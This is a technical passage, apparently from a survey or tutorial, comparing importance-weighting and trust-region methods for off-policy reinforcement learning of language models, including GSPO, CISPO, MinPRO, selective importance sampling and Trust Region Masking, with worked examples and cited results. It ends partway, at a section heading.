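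Since $\log w$ is a sum of many independent terms, it is approximately normal, so $w$ is approximately lognormal. The mean of $w$ is 1, so $\log w$ has mean $-s^2/2$ and $w^2$ has mean $e^{s^2}$. In a large batch, the ESS is then $e^{-s^2}B$, which is about 8% of $B$ at 1,000 tokens and 0.005% at 4,000.

Under the same approximation, the heaviest 1/18 of answers carry about half of the expected total weight when answers are 1,000 tokens long. At 4,000 tokens, the heaviest 1/1,300 carry half. A batch of 512 answers of that length will usually contain none of these. Its measured ESS will then be too high, so a reasonable ESS from a small batch of long answers is weak evidence that the weights are sound.

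Real token ratios are not independent, and a few tokens change far more than the rest, so these percentages are only illustrative. Huang and colleagues measured the ESS while training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH with a lag of up to ten updates. The ESS declined and then collapsed, after which the KL between generator and learner rose sharply and accuracy fell. Their reference ESS without lag was the whole batch on MATH, where answers had at most 2,048 tokens, but 55% of the batch on tool-use problems with up to 12,288 tokens. They use the ESS to adjust the learning rate as well as to diagnose training problems.

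### What token ratios leave out

Most trainers avoid the exact weight by giving each token its own ratio. For the gradient term of token $t$, the exact weight has three factors:

$$w=\underbrace{\rho_1\cdots\rho_{t-1}}_{\text{reaching this point}}\times\underbrace{\rho_t}_{\text{choosing this token}}\times\underbrace{\rho_{t+1}\cdots\rho_T}_{\text{continuing from here}}$$

Token-level weighting keeps only the middle factor, the probability ratio for the token itself. Without the first factor, which covers the text before the token, that text counts as often as the old model μ wrote it, even if the current model π would rarely write it. Without the last factor, which covers the text after the token, the token's reward reflects how well μ finished the answer instead of how well π would.

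Suppose a model starts each answer with method A or method B. The old model chose A 20% of the time, and the current one chooses it 60% of the time. Unless the weights correct for this difference, the tokens that follow A get a third of the total weight they should have, because A starts 20% of the stored answers instead of 60%.

With token ratios, the update steers the model away from A, its better method, because the old model often failed after choosing A. The policy gradient pushes the score of A up by 0.4 when A appears and down by 0.6 when B does, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.024. With the current model's success rate after A, it would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = +0.072.

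Zheng and colleagues justify token-level weighting as a first-order approximation. If each ratio is $1+\delta_t$, the sequence weight is

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

as long as the products of different δ's are negligible. That depends on their sum, not only on the size of each one. With 1,000 tokens and every δ at 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. With every δ at 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives 2. A ratio of 1.001 would look on-policy in any log of token statistics.

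### Truncating and masking the sequence weight

Other methods keep the sequence weight but replace it with some function φ($w$) that varies less. Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, give a useful way to see the cost. Weighting old answers by φ($w$) is the same as averaging over

$$\tau(y)=\mu(y)\,\varphi(w(y))$$

instead of over π. (The values of τ need not sum to one.) If φ is always 1, τ is the old policy. If φ($w$) = $w$, it is the current one. Everything else trains towards some third distribution, and the choice of φ determines which.

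*Truncated importance sampling* uses min($w$, $C$), so τ is the smaller of π and $C\mu$. Answers whose weight exceeds $C$ still count, but less than they should. *Masked importance sampling* uses $w$ when $w\le C$ and 0 otherwise, which removes those answers altogether. For a gradient contribution $f$, the biases are

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\max(w-C,0)\,f\big]\quad\text{(truncation)},\qquad -\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w\,\mathbf 1\{w>C\}\,f\big]\quad\text{(masking)}$$

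where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{w>C\}$ is 1 when the weight exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Under the lognormal approximation with $C=8$, the trade looks like this. "Lost" is the share of π's probability that no longer counts.

| Weight | Lost at 1,000 tokens | ESS at 1,000 tokens | Lost at 4,000 tokens | ESS at 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0.005% |
| Truncated | 16% | 24% | 72% | 6% |
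| Masked | 30% | 28% | 82% | 7% |

At 1,000 tokens, truncation triples the effective sample size (ESS) but adds moderate bias. At 4,000, it raises the ESS about a thousandfold but removes nearly three quarters of the target distribution's probability mass. The lost mass is on answers that the current model has become much more likely to write.

Truncation and masking also work on single tokens, with ρ in place of $w$. Token ratios are already biased because they leave out the prefix and continuation, and the caps add more bias. Qi, Liu and colleagues compared token-level and whole-answer corrections for the software gap in their BF16 experiments on solvable mathematics problems. GRPO with truncated token ratios peaked at 82% accuracy in one framework and 88% in the other, then collapsed. Masking whole answers kept training stable but made learning slow, which they attribute to the high variance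 of the sequence weight.

Masking did worse than truncation when the lag was longer. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems with a lag of up to 12 updates, and tried limits of 2 and 8 on sequence weights, token ratios and geometric means. Truncating the sequence weight at 8 postponed collapse the longest but did not prevent it. Masking by sequence weight discarded nearly every answer, probably because their masks also set a lower limit and the typical weight of a long answer is far below 1. The test was severe, since they also chose GPUs known for large rounding differences between sampler and trainer. Even when the gap is small, truncation isn't always an improvement. In the earlier comparison of mixture-of-experts models, a fixed cap scored below the exact ratio on the smallest model.

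None of these caps raises a small weight, and Chen and colleagues argue that a small weight is harmful when the answer was correct. The current model has become less likely to write that answer, so it is a good one to relearn, but with a weight near zero it has almost no effect on training. A wrong answer with a weight near zero has already become much less likely, so training doesn't need to reduce its probability further. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, gives every answer with a positive reward a weight of 1 and caps the weight of the others at 1.

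Chen and colleagues use smooth curves instead. Their φ falls to zero when $w$ is very large and, for wrong answers only, also when $w$ is very small. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at three levels of rollout reuse. Late in training, their method had a higher training score than every clipping method in all six settings.

### GSPO and the geometric mean

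Group Sequence Policy Optimization, or GSPO, also gives all tokens of an answer the same weight. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) summarises the reasoning: the reward belongs to the whole answer, so the weight should too. But GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product:

$$s=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t\Big)^{1/T}=w^{1/T}$$

If the token log-ratios of a 1,000-token answer add up to −2, the exact weight is $e^{-2}$ = 0.135, and GSPO's is $e^{-0.002}$ = 0.998. For a second answer of the same length whose log-ratios add up to +2, the exact weight is 7.39 and GSPO's is 1.002. The second answer should count about 55 times as much as the first, but GSPO weights them almost equally.

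GSPO averages over a distribution τ proportional to $\mu^{1-1/T}\pi^{1/T}$, where μ is the old policy, π is the current policy and T is the number of tokens in the answer. For 1,000 tokens, the exponents are 0.999 and 0.001, so τ is almost the same as the old policy. The correction also depends on length. If the exact weight is 0.135, GSPO gives an answer of 1,000 tokens a weight of 0.998 and an answer of 100 tokens a weight of 0.980.

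The ratio $s$ still measures how far an answer has drifted, and GSPO applies the usual clipping rule to it with very narrow limits. In the experiments of Li, Li and colleagues, the lower limit was 0.0003 below 1. At that limit, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses its gradient once its log-ratios sum to less than about −0.3, an exact weight of 0.74. For 10,000 tokens the threshold is about −3, an exact weight of 0.05, so long answers can drift much further before the rule removes their gradient. *HISPO* (2026) raises a different objection, that the rule treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, so a few tokens with large changes can remove the gradient from all the others.

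*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that removing the importance weights from GSPO, while keeping the same clipping, barely changed the learning curve of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. This is expected, since a weight of 0.998 has almost the same effect as a weight of 1. GSPO therefore can't be relied on to correct the mismatch between π and μ, even though it often trains more stably than GRPO.

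### CISPO: capping the ratio but keeping the token

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduced Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) because GRPO's clipping removed certain rare tokens from the gradient after the first update on a batch. Rare tokens reach the clipping limit easily because it applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013, its ratio is 1.3, above the usual limit of 1.2, although its probability has risen by only 0.3 percentage points. A common token that rises from 0.80 to 0.95 has a ratio of about 1.19 and stays within the limit.

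CISPO caps the ratio and keeps the gradient. For each token, the contribution is

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\;A\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and the trainer treats the first factor as a constant when it differentiates. The earlier token with advantage 1.73 and ratio 1.5, which contributed nothing under GRPO's limit of 1.2, contributes 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08 times the gradient of its log-probability under CISPO with the same limit.

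*MiniMax-M1* describes the bias from capping as slight. The cap reduces the influence of the tokens whose probability has risen most under π, and the missing prefix and continuation remain a second source of bias. CISPO also removes the limit that clipping imposed, so training keeps raising the probability of a token with positive advantage however far it has already risen. Developers evidently find this tradeoff acceptable, since *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using a version of CISPO for later models.

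### Prefix ratios

Weighting token $t$ by the product of all ratios up to and including its own is a compromise between token ratios and the sequence weight. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that this prefix weight gives an unbiased gradient with lower variance than the full sequence weight. Given any prefix, the ratios of later tokens average 1 under μ, so leaving them out removes noise without changing the expected value.

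The proof requires a token-level advantage that depends only on the text so far and on how well π would continue from it. GRPO instead gives every token the advantage of the finished answer, which depends on the tokens μ generated afterwards. In the example with methods A and B, the prefix weight would correct the tokens after A but leave the first choice with the wrong sign.

Variance also remains a problem late in an answer. With a standard deviation of 0.05 per token, the ESS of the prefix weight is 78% of the batch at token 100 and 0.005% at token 4,000. Zhang, Ye and colleagues clip the prefix weight within limits that widen, on a logarithmic scale, with the square root of $t$. This matches the growth of its standard deviation, so clipping affects a similar share of tokens at every position. On competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, their method scored higher on average than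 GRPO and GSPO at both 4 and 14 billion parameters.

Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, start from the same theory but abandon the product. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies a token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it:

$$\Big(\min_{i<t}\rho_i\Big)\,\rho_t$$

It then caps the result and keeps every token's gradient, as CISPO does. The table shows the weights before capping for a five-token answer whose third token has become much less likely.

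| Weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token ratio | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Prefix product | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| MinPRO | 1.10 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sequence weight | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

MinPRO is close to the prefix product here because the answer is short. In a long answer, many ratios slightly above 1 can bring the product back up after one small ratio, but the minimum can't rise.

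Lei and colleagues tested it by holding back each batch of rollouts for a fixed number of steps, with 16 updates per step. The table gives Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. M2PO masks tokens until the spread of the remaining ratios falls below a limit.

| Method | Lag 0–15 | Lag 32–47 | Lag 64–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
| GSPO | 59.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
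| CISPO | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| M2PO | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| MinPRO | 59.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% |

At a lag of 256 to 271 updates, MinPRO still reached 57.2%. The methods hardly differ when the data is nearly fresh, so these results matter mainly for training on old data. Each score comes from the run's best checkpoint, chosen on the same benchmarks, and this choice hides late failures. CISPO's training reward collapsed in these runs, even without the added delay, yet its best checkpoint was far better than GRPO's.

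A second comparison, at a lag of 64 to 79, raises doubts about why MinPRO works. Weighting by the prefix product, the theoretically recommended choice, scored 52.7%, less than the 56.6% for CISPO, which uses no prefix information. The geometric mean of the prefix scored 57.3% and the minimum 58.3%. Reducing variance evidently mattered more in this comparison than removing bias.

MinPRO's weight also doesn't approximate the exact prefix weight on average. Exact prefix weights average 1 under μ at every position, but MinPRO's averaged 0.25 in the first tenth of an answer and 0.20 in the last, while CISPO's stayed within half a percent of 1. MinPRO acts more like a discount on everything that follows a token the current model would avoid. Part of its benefit could come from smaller updates overall, though an optimizer that rescales gradients, such as Adam, would cancel much of a uniform reduction.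 Running CISPO with all its weights cut to a fifth would help settle this.

### Selective Importance Sampling

Li, Li and colleagues try to turn old tokens into on-policy ones. Their method, Selective Importance Sampling (SIS), adapts rejection sampling, a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. At each position, the trainer finds the largest token ratio in the vocabulary, $M$, and accepts the stored token with probability ρ/$M$. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ordinary ratio. To save computation, the trainer searches for the maximum only among μ's most likely tokens, 10 to 50 of them in these experiments. This added about 1% to the time per step.

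The accepted tokens follow π's distribution at that position. A token $v$ appears with probability μ($v$) and is then accepted with probability π($v$)/($M$μ($v$)), so both happen with probability π($v$)/$M$. Dividing by the overall acceptance rate, 1/$M$, gives π($v$) as the probability that an accepted token is $v$.

SIS trains on both accepted and rejected tokens, and the mixture is biased, although Li, Li and colleagues conclude that a weight of 1 for accepted tokens introduces no bias. In the three-token example, $M$ is 1.5.

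| Token | μ | π | Chance of acceptance | Total weight under SIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| no | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| maybe | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The last column should equal π. Instead, "yes" counts for 0.2, exactly as it would with no correction, because the token with the largest ratio always passes the test and so always gets a weight of 1. Training only on accepted tokens would restore the right proportions at this position but discard a third of the data. In general, SIS gives token $v$ a total weight of

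$$\pi(v)\Big(1+\frac{1-\rho(v)}{M}\Big)$$

which is too small for tokens that have become more likely and too large for the rest.

The paper also argues that SIS reduces the error of token-level weighting. Its bound on that error grows as $e^D-1$, where $D$ is the sum of |log ρ| over the answer, and accepted tokens add nothing to $D$. But the bound then measures the distance to a sequence weight built from the modified ratios instead of the true weight. If every token were accepted, the bound would be zero even for an answer whose exact weight is 0.135. The original bound is also too loose to be useful, since with the ratios assumed above, $D$ is about 40 at 1,000 tokens, and $e^{40}$ is more than 10¹⁷.

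The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. The table shows Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with four updates per batch.

| Base method | Without SIS | With SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio, no clipping | 48.13% | 51.81% |
| GRPO | 49.05% | 52.59% |
| DAPO | 51.24% | 55.14% |
| GSPO | 52.44% | 53.54% |
| CISPO | 54.44% | not tested |

SIS also helped in every pairing on a larger mixture-of-experts model, on search tasks and on a Llama model. If it worked by correcting for old data, its gains should grow as the data ages, but they showed no such trend. With 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch, the gains were 3.5, 2.5 and 3.3 points for GRPO, 3.9, 1.9 and 4.1 for DAPO, and 1.1, 2.1 and 1.2 for GSPO.

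A likelier explanation is that SIS switches off most of the clipping. An accepted token has a ratio of 1, so GRPO's clipping rule never removes its gradient, and 80 to 95% of tokens were accepted in the mathematics runs. CISPO, which also keeps those gradients, did better than GRPO with SIS. But clipping can't fully explain the gain, because SIS also helped when there was no clipping. In that setting, SIS mixes weights of 1 with plain token ratios, and it scored 51.81%, well above the 47.26% and 48.13% that the two gave separately. Li, Li and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so some of that difference may be chance. These results give CISPO users no clear reason to switch.

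### A buffer with answers from several policies

A replay buffer usually holds answers from several versions of the model, so there is more than one option for the denominator of the importance weight. The simplest is the answer's probability under the version that wrote it, which keeps the average unbiased and requires only the logged probabilities.

Alternatively, the trainer can treat the whole buffer as a sample from a mixture. If version $j$ wrote a share $\alpha_j$ of the answers, the weight is

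$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\sum_j\alpha_j\,\mu_j(y)}$$

This is *multiple importance sampling* with the balance heuristic, which Tong and colleagues take from Art Owen's textbook on Monte Carlo methods. The method is valid if every version drew its prompts from the same pool in the same way.

Suppose two versions of the policy each wrote half of the buffer. An answer has a probability of 0.01 under the older version, 0.09 under the newer one and 0.10 under π. Dividing π's probability by that of the version that wrote the answer gives a weight of 10 if it was the older version and 1.11 if it was the newer one. The mixture's probability is 0.05, so the mixture weight is 2 whichever version wrote the answer. Both methods give the answer the same expected total weight, 0.10 per rollout drawn from the buffer, but the mixture avoids the weight of 10.

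Fresh data makes the mixture especially well behaved. If the current policy wrote a share α of the answers, the denominator is at least απ($y$), and no weight can exceed 1/α. In a batch like that of Yoo and colleagues, where two in three rollouts are fresh, the largest possible weight would be 1.5, however long the answers. (Their priority rule would still need its own correction.) With a single old version, the mixture weight is

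$$\frac{w}{\alpha w+1-\alpha}$$

At α = 2/3, an exact weight of 10 becomes 1.43 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Unlike truncation, this adds no bias, because the fresh answers supply the rest of the weight. The fresh answers must be weighted with the same formula, though, so the trainer also has to know how likely the old version was to write them.

Owen proves that no other unbiased way of combining the versions can have much lower variance. The balance heuristic's variance exceeds that of any alternative by at most

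$$\left(\frac{1}{\min_j n_j}-\frac{1}{\sum_j n_j}\right)I^2$$

where $n_j$ is the number of answers from version $j$ and $I$ the quantity to estimate. With ten versions and 100 answers from each, the bracket is 0.009. If one version contributed a single answer, it is close to 1 and the guarantee means little.

The mixture weight takes a lot of computation because it requires every answer's probability under every version in the buffer. With ten versions, the trainer would have to keep ten sets of model weights and run up to nine extra forward passes per answer, which could cancel out the computation that replay saves. Tong and colleagues consider the true mixture intractable for answers that several versions generated in turn, because it depends on when the system switched model weights.

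Most trainers will therefore weight each answer using the policy version that generated it. They can still limit the influence of the oldest versions without discarding them by computing a weighted average for each version and combining these averages in fixed proportions that sum to one, which keeps the result unbiased. Since variance is roughly inversely proportional to ESS, giving each version a share proportional to its typical ESS comes close to minimising the variance. If one version's answers have an ESS of 5 and another's have 45, the first should supply 10% of the gradient and the second 90%. The proportions should come from earlier batches, because computing them from the current batch's weights would reintroduce a small bias.

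## Why staying close to the old policy makes its data usable

Token ratios correct for each choice of token, but not for how the current policy π would have reached that point or how it would continue. The resulting error is small if π is close enough to the behaviour policy μ. The policies that are close enough form the *trust region*, and trust-region theory gives an upper bound on the error.

### Changing one choice at a time

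Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward when π writes the answers. Weighting old answers by the exact sequence weight $w$ gives the difference between the two policies, $J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[(w-1)R]$. For an answer of $T$ tokens with a single reward at the end, Qi and colleagues split this *performance-difference identity* into two parts:

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big]}_{\text{surrogate }L}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[R\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big]}_{\text{error }\Delta}$$

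The *surrogate* adds up, over every token $t$, the change in expected reward if π chose only that token and μ wrote the rest of the answer. A trainer can estimate this sum from old rollouts, and its gradient is the policy gradient with token ratios. Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the surrogate, because each $\rho_t-1$ averages to zero under μ. The error term accounts for how changing one token alters the value of changing a later one.

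In the earlier example, the old model chose method A 20% of the time and succeeded in half of those answers. The current model chooses A 60% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those answers. Method B works 60% of the time for both models. The expected reward rises from 0.58 to 0.78. Changing only the choice of method would lower it by 0.04, because the old model was worse at A than at B. Changing only what follows the choice would raise it by just 0.08, because the old model rarely chose A. The surrogate is the sum of these two changes, 0.04, and the other 0.16 of the increase comes from their interaction.

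The table shows what happens if the model moves only part of the way.

| Distance moved | Surrogate | Interaction (−Δ) | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the way | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Half | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| A tenth | 0.004 | 0.0016 | 0.0056 |

As the new policy gets closer to the old one, the surrogate shrinks in proportion to the distance between them, while the interaction shrinks with the square of that distance. The surrogate therefore approximates the true gain well when the two policies are close.

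### From mixed policies to trust regions

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an equivalent identity for learners that discount future rewards. They defined the advantage of a choice as the amount by which it raises the old policy's expected reward. A new policy's gain is the sum of these advantages over the situations that the new policy reaches. Old data comes from the situations that the old policy reached, so the surrogate uses those instead.

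To keep the resulting error small, Kakade and Langford mixed two policies. At each step, the learner follows a candidate policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. With a discount γ and rewards of at most $R_{\max}$, the gain is at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\bar A-\frac{2\alpha R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big)$$

where $\bar A$ is the candidate's average advantage in the situations that the old policy reaches. The best α guarantees a gain of $\bar A^2/8R_{\max}$. Half that α guarantees three quarters as much, and twice that α guarantees nothing.

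Mixed policies are rarely practical. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by replacing α with the largest TV in any situation, and then replaced TV with KL. The theory's recommended penalty would have made the steps very small, so they limited KL instead. Enforcing this limit in every situation was impractical, so they limited the average KL, which they described as a heuristic. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proved that a limit on average KL also limits how much performance can fall in the worst case.

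### Two penalties that grow with length

The discounted penalty contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is infinite for a language model because its final reward has no discount. Qi and colleagues therefore derived bounds for answers of finite length. In the error term, the average size of $\rho_t-1$ is twice the TV at token $t$. The other factor averages at most twice the TV between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the answer. That second TV is no larger than the number of remaining tokens times the maximum TV at any token, and it is also never larger than 1. These two limits lead to two bounds:

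$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L-2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)\ \ge\ L-4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_t\Big]$$

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, $D_t$ the TV at token $t$, and $D_{\max}$ the largest TV in any context.

Suppose ξ is 1 and an answer has 1,000 tokens. If the maximum TV is 0.01, the maximum-TV penalty is 2 × 1,000 × 999 × 0.0001, or about 200, which is too large to be useful when the reward is between 0 and 1. If the TV averages 0.0001 per token, the expected sum is 0.1 and the summed-TV penalty is 0.4.

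These results describe different amounts of drift, so they do not show that the summed-TV bound is always better. If no token's TV exceeded 0.0001, the maximum-TV penalty would be only 0.02. But a single high-TV context makes that penalty enormous, even if the context is rare.

At the same TV per token, doubling a rollout's length doubles the summed-TV penalty and roughly quadruples the maximum-TV penalty. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stale but Stable* that the relevant quantity is the cumulative TV, not the per-token average that training logs often report. Like exact importance weights, the bounds assume that top-p sampling has not removed any token that π can produce.

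### When a bound guarantees improvement

An update is guaranteed to improve on μ only if the surrogate gain exceeds the penalty. With the summed-TV bound, this never happens, because the gain is at most 2ξ times the summed TV and the penalty is twice that. In the example with an average TV of 0.0001, the gain is at most 0.2 and the penalty is 0.4.

Qi and colleagues describe the summed-TV bound as tighter for long answers, but it is never stronger than a much simpler argument. The expected rewards of two policies can differ by at most 2ξ times their summed TV, here 0.2, whatever the surrogate is. Keeping the summed TV small therefore limits the possible loss from an update but doesn't show that the update helps.

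The maximum-TV bound can guarantee improvement only if the maximum TV is below $1/(T-1)$, or about 0.001 for 1,000 tokens. Most updates need a much lower value, because few of their changes raise the reward as much as possible. For example, if the surrogate gain for 1,000 tokens is 200 times the maximum TV, a tenth of the largest possible gain, the maximum TV must be below about 0.0001.

| Maximum TV | Surrogate gain | Penalty | Guaranteed change in reward |
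|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | at least +0.0018 |
| 0.00005 | 0.010 | 0.005 | at least +0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.020 | 0.020 | about 0 |
| 0.0002 | 0.040 | 0.080 | at least −0.040 |

The smallest step has the smallest penalty but guarantees only about a third of the best result. If the surrogate gain is negative, shrinking the step never makes the update worthwhile.

Replay adds another difficulty because the bounds compare π with the policy that generated the data, μ, not with the model just before the update. If μ solves 40% of problems and the current model solves 50%, an update that lowers this to 45% still improves on μ. The bounds guarantee an improvement over the current model only if the surrogate rises by more than the sum of two penalties, one for the model before the update and one for the model after it.

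If the current model is already at a maximum TV distance of 0.0001 from μ, each penalty is about 0.02 for a small step, so the surrogate has to rise by about 0.04. A smaller step doesn't help, because the gain shrinks towards zero while the penalties remain. Small steps on old data often work in practice, but these bounds cannot explain why.

### Tighter bounds for long answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reduce how quickly the error bound grows with the sequence length $T$. At each position, they multiply the change in the next-token choice by the shift in the distribution of the preceding text. KL adds up over tokens, and by Pinsker's inequality TV grows at most with the square root of KL. The shift therefore grows at most with the square root of the position, whereas the classical bound lets it grow by the maximum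 TV with every token. With this slower growth, the total error grows at most with $T^{1.5}$.

A *mixed* bound limits the error to at most $4T D_{\max}D_{\text{seq}}$, where $D_{\text{seq}}$ is the TV between the two policies' distributions over whole answers, which limits the shift at every position. An *adaptive* bound replaces the maximum TV at each position with the average TV at that position, which helps when most of the drift is at a few positions.

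The paper's example has 4,096 tokens, a maximum KL of 0.0001, a maximum TV of 0.005 and a whole-answer TV of 0.05.

| Bound | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | $T^2$ | 839 |
| Classical, with the shift capped at 1 | $T$ | 79.9 |
| Square-root shift | $T^{1.5}$ | 24.7 |
| Mixed | $T$ | 4.1 |

The mixed bound is about 200 times smaller than the classical one but still far too large to be useful. It guarantees improvement only if the surrogate gain exceeds 4.1, whereas rewards in the example lie between 0 and 1, and a whole-answer TV of 0.05 limits the change in expected reward to 0.05. The paper calls its guarantees non-vacuous, but this holds only with much less drift than in its example. For the square-root bound based on KL alone, the error is $\tfrac43T^{1.5}$ times the maximum KL, which falls below 1 only when the maximum KL is below about 0.000003.

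When a model works in several turns, training can also treat each turn as one action, weighted by the product of its token ratios. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proves that this avoids an extra penalty for drift within a turn. However, the product varies more than the individual token ratios do.

### Why Trust Region Masking drops whole answers

All the bounds in the paper rely on worst-case divergences, except for one factor in the adaptive bound, which is an average. The adaptive bound still needs a maximum to limit the effect of the rest of the answer. An average cannot replace that maximum, because a context that occurs once in a million answers can have a KL of 1 yet add almost nothing to the average.

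Trust Region Masking drops a whole answer if the KL exceeds a threshold at any token. Masking only the tokens with large divergence isn't enough, because the two policies remain just as far apart and the remaining tokens still follow text that the current policy might not write. The method divides the gradient by the original batch size, so a dropped answer counts as zero.

The exact test requires the sampler's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. When these take too much space to store, Li, Liu and colleagues suggest testing ½(log ρ)² for single tokens and the average of ρ − 1 − log ρ over an answer. The expected value of ρ − 1 − log ρ under μ equals the KL, but the guarantee requires the exact values.

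It also requires the KL to stay below the threshold in every context that μ could reach, including those that no rollout visited. If this condition holds, the mask removes nothing, so dropping even one answer shows that the condition is false and the guarantee no longer applies. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and say that masking also serves to test the condition and remove the noisiest gradients. They recommend keeping acceptance above 70%, but by their own argument even a 99% acceptance rate shows that the condition is false.

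They also derive a guarantee without this condition, which subtracts the share of dropped answers, the whole-answer TV, and a bound on the error from accepted answers from the surrogate gain. If the first two are both 5%, the surrogate gain must exceed 0.1 plus the error bound to guarantee improvement. This bound grows exponentially with answer length. If every |log ρ| is at most 0.01, the factor for the first token of a 1,000-token answer is about 22,000.

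In experiments with Qwen3-8B-Base, training was stable with a maximum-KL threshold of 0.05, 500 times the value in the theoretical example. A threshold of 0.001 on the average KL also worked. Looser thresholds of 0.1 on the maximum and 0.002 on the average each failed alone but worked together. These results support masking as a practical method, but the thresholds are too loose for the theoretical guarantee to explain them.

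A limit on the maximum also penalizes long answers. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the limit, about 90% of 1,000-token answers pass but only 37% of 10,000-token answers do. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest a simpler test that averages |ρ − 1| over the answer, with a threshold between 0.03 and 0.10. This removes most of the length bias but allows far too much drift for the bounds to be useful. Even an average of 0.03 corresponds to a TV of 0.015 per token, which gives a summed-TV penalty of 60 for 1,000 tokens.

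*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses an average. At each position it computes a KL divergence over two outcomes, the sampled token and all other tokens combined, and it drops the answer if the mean exceeds a threshold. The paper compares this with masking single tokens by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with each method at the same threshold of 0.001. Training remained stable for 2,160 steps when whole answers were dropped, and ended at 53.1% on the AMC23 mathematics benchmark. With token masking, accuracy peaked at 51.9% and had collapsed to 26.3% by step 1,237.

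The same threshold is not equally strict for tokens and whole answers, because single-token values vary much more than an answer's mean. The token mask also removed updates that would have moved π back towards μ. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dropping whole answers.

A longer experiment compared the whole-answer rule with no rule at a lag of about four updates. After nearly 5,900 updates, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 33.7% on two AIME competitions with the rule and 30.6% without it. The run with the rule scored higher at all seven evaluations after update 5,000, but the experiment included only one run of each kind.

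Dropping whole answers works, but Qi and colleagues also kept training stable by masking single tokens. They chose which tokens to mask with a divergence test that applies only when an update pushes π further from μ.

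## Choosing and setting the limit on each update

A trainer can limit an update by removing the gradient of individual tokens, by dropping whole answers, or by subtracting a penalty from the objective. The table gives a typical form of each method.

| Limit | Rule | What it blocks | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping | Remove a token's gradient if A > 0 and ρ > 1.2, or if A < 0 and ρ < 0.8 | Even tiny changes to rare tokens | Shifts of up to 0.2 in the probability of common tokens |
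| Asymmetric clipping (Clip-Higher) | The same, with an upper limit of 1.28 | Nearly the same updates | Slightly larger increases |
| Divergence mask | Remove a token's gradient if the update pushes ρ away from 1 and the divergence exceeds δ | Large shifts of probability | Large ratios on rare tokens |
| Sequence mask | Drop an answer if A < 0 and its average log(μ/π) exceeds δ | Wrong answers that π has become much less likely to write | Every correct answer, however old |
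| KL penalty | Subtract β times the KL from the objective | Nothing outright | Any change whose reward outweighs the penalty |

### What ratio clipping gets wrong

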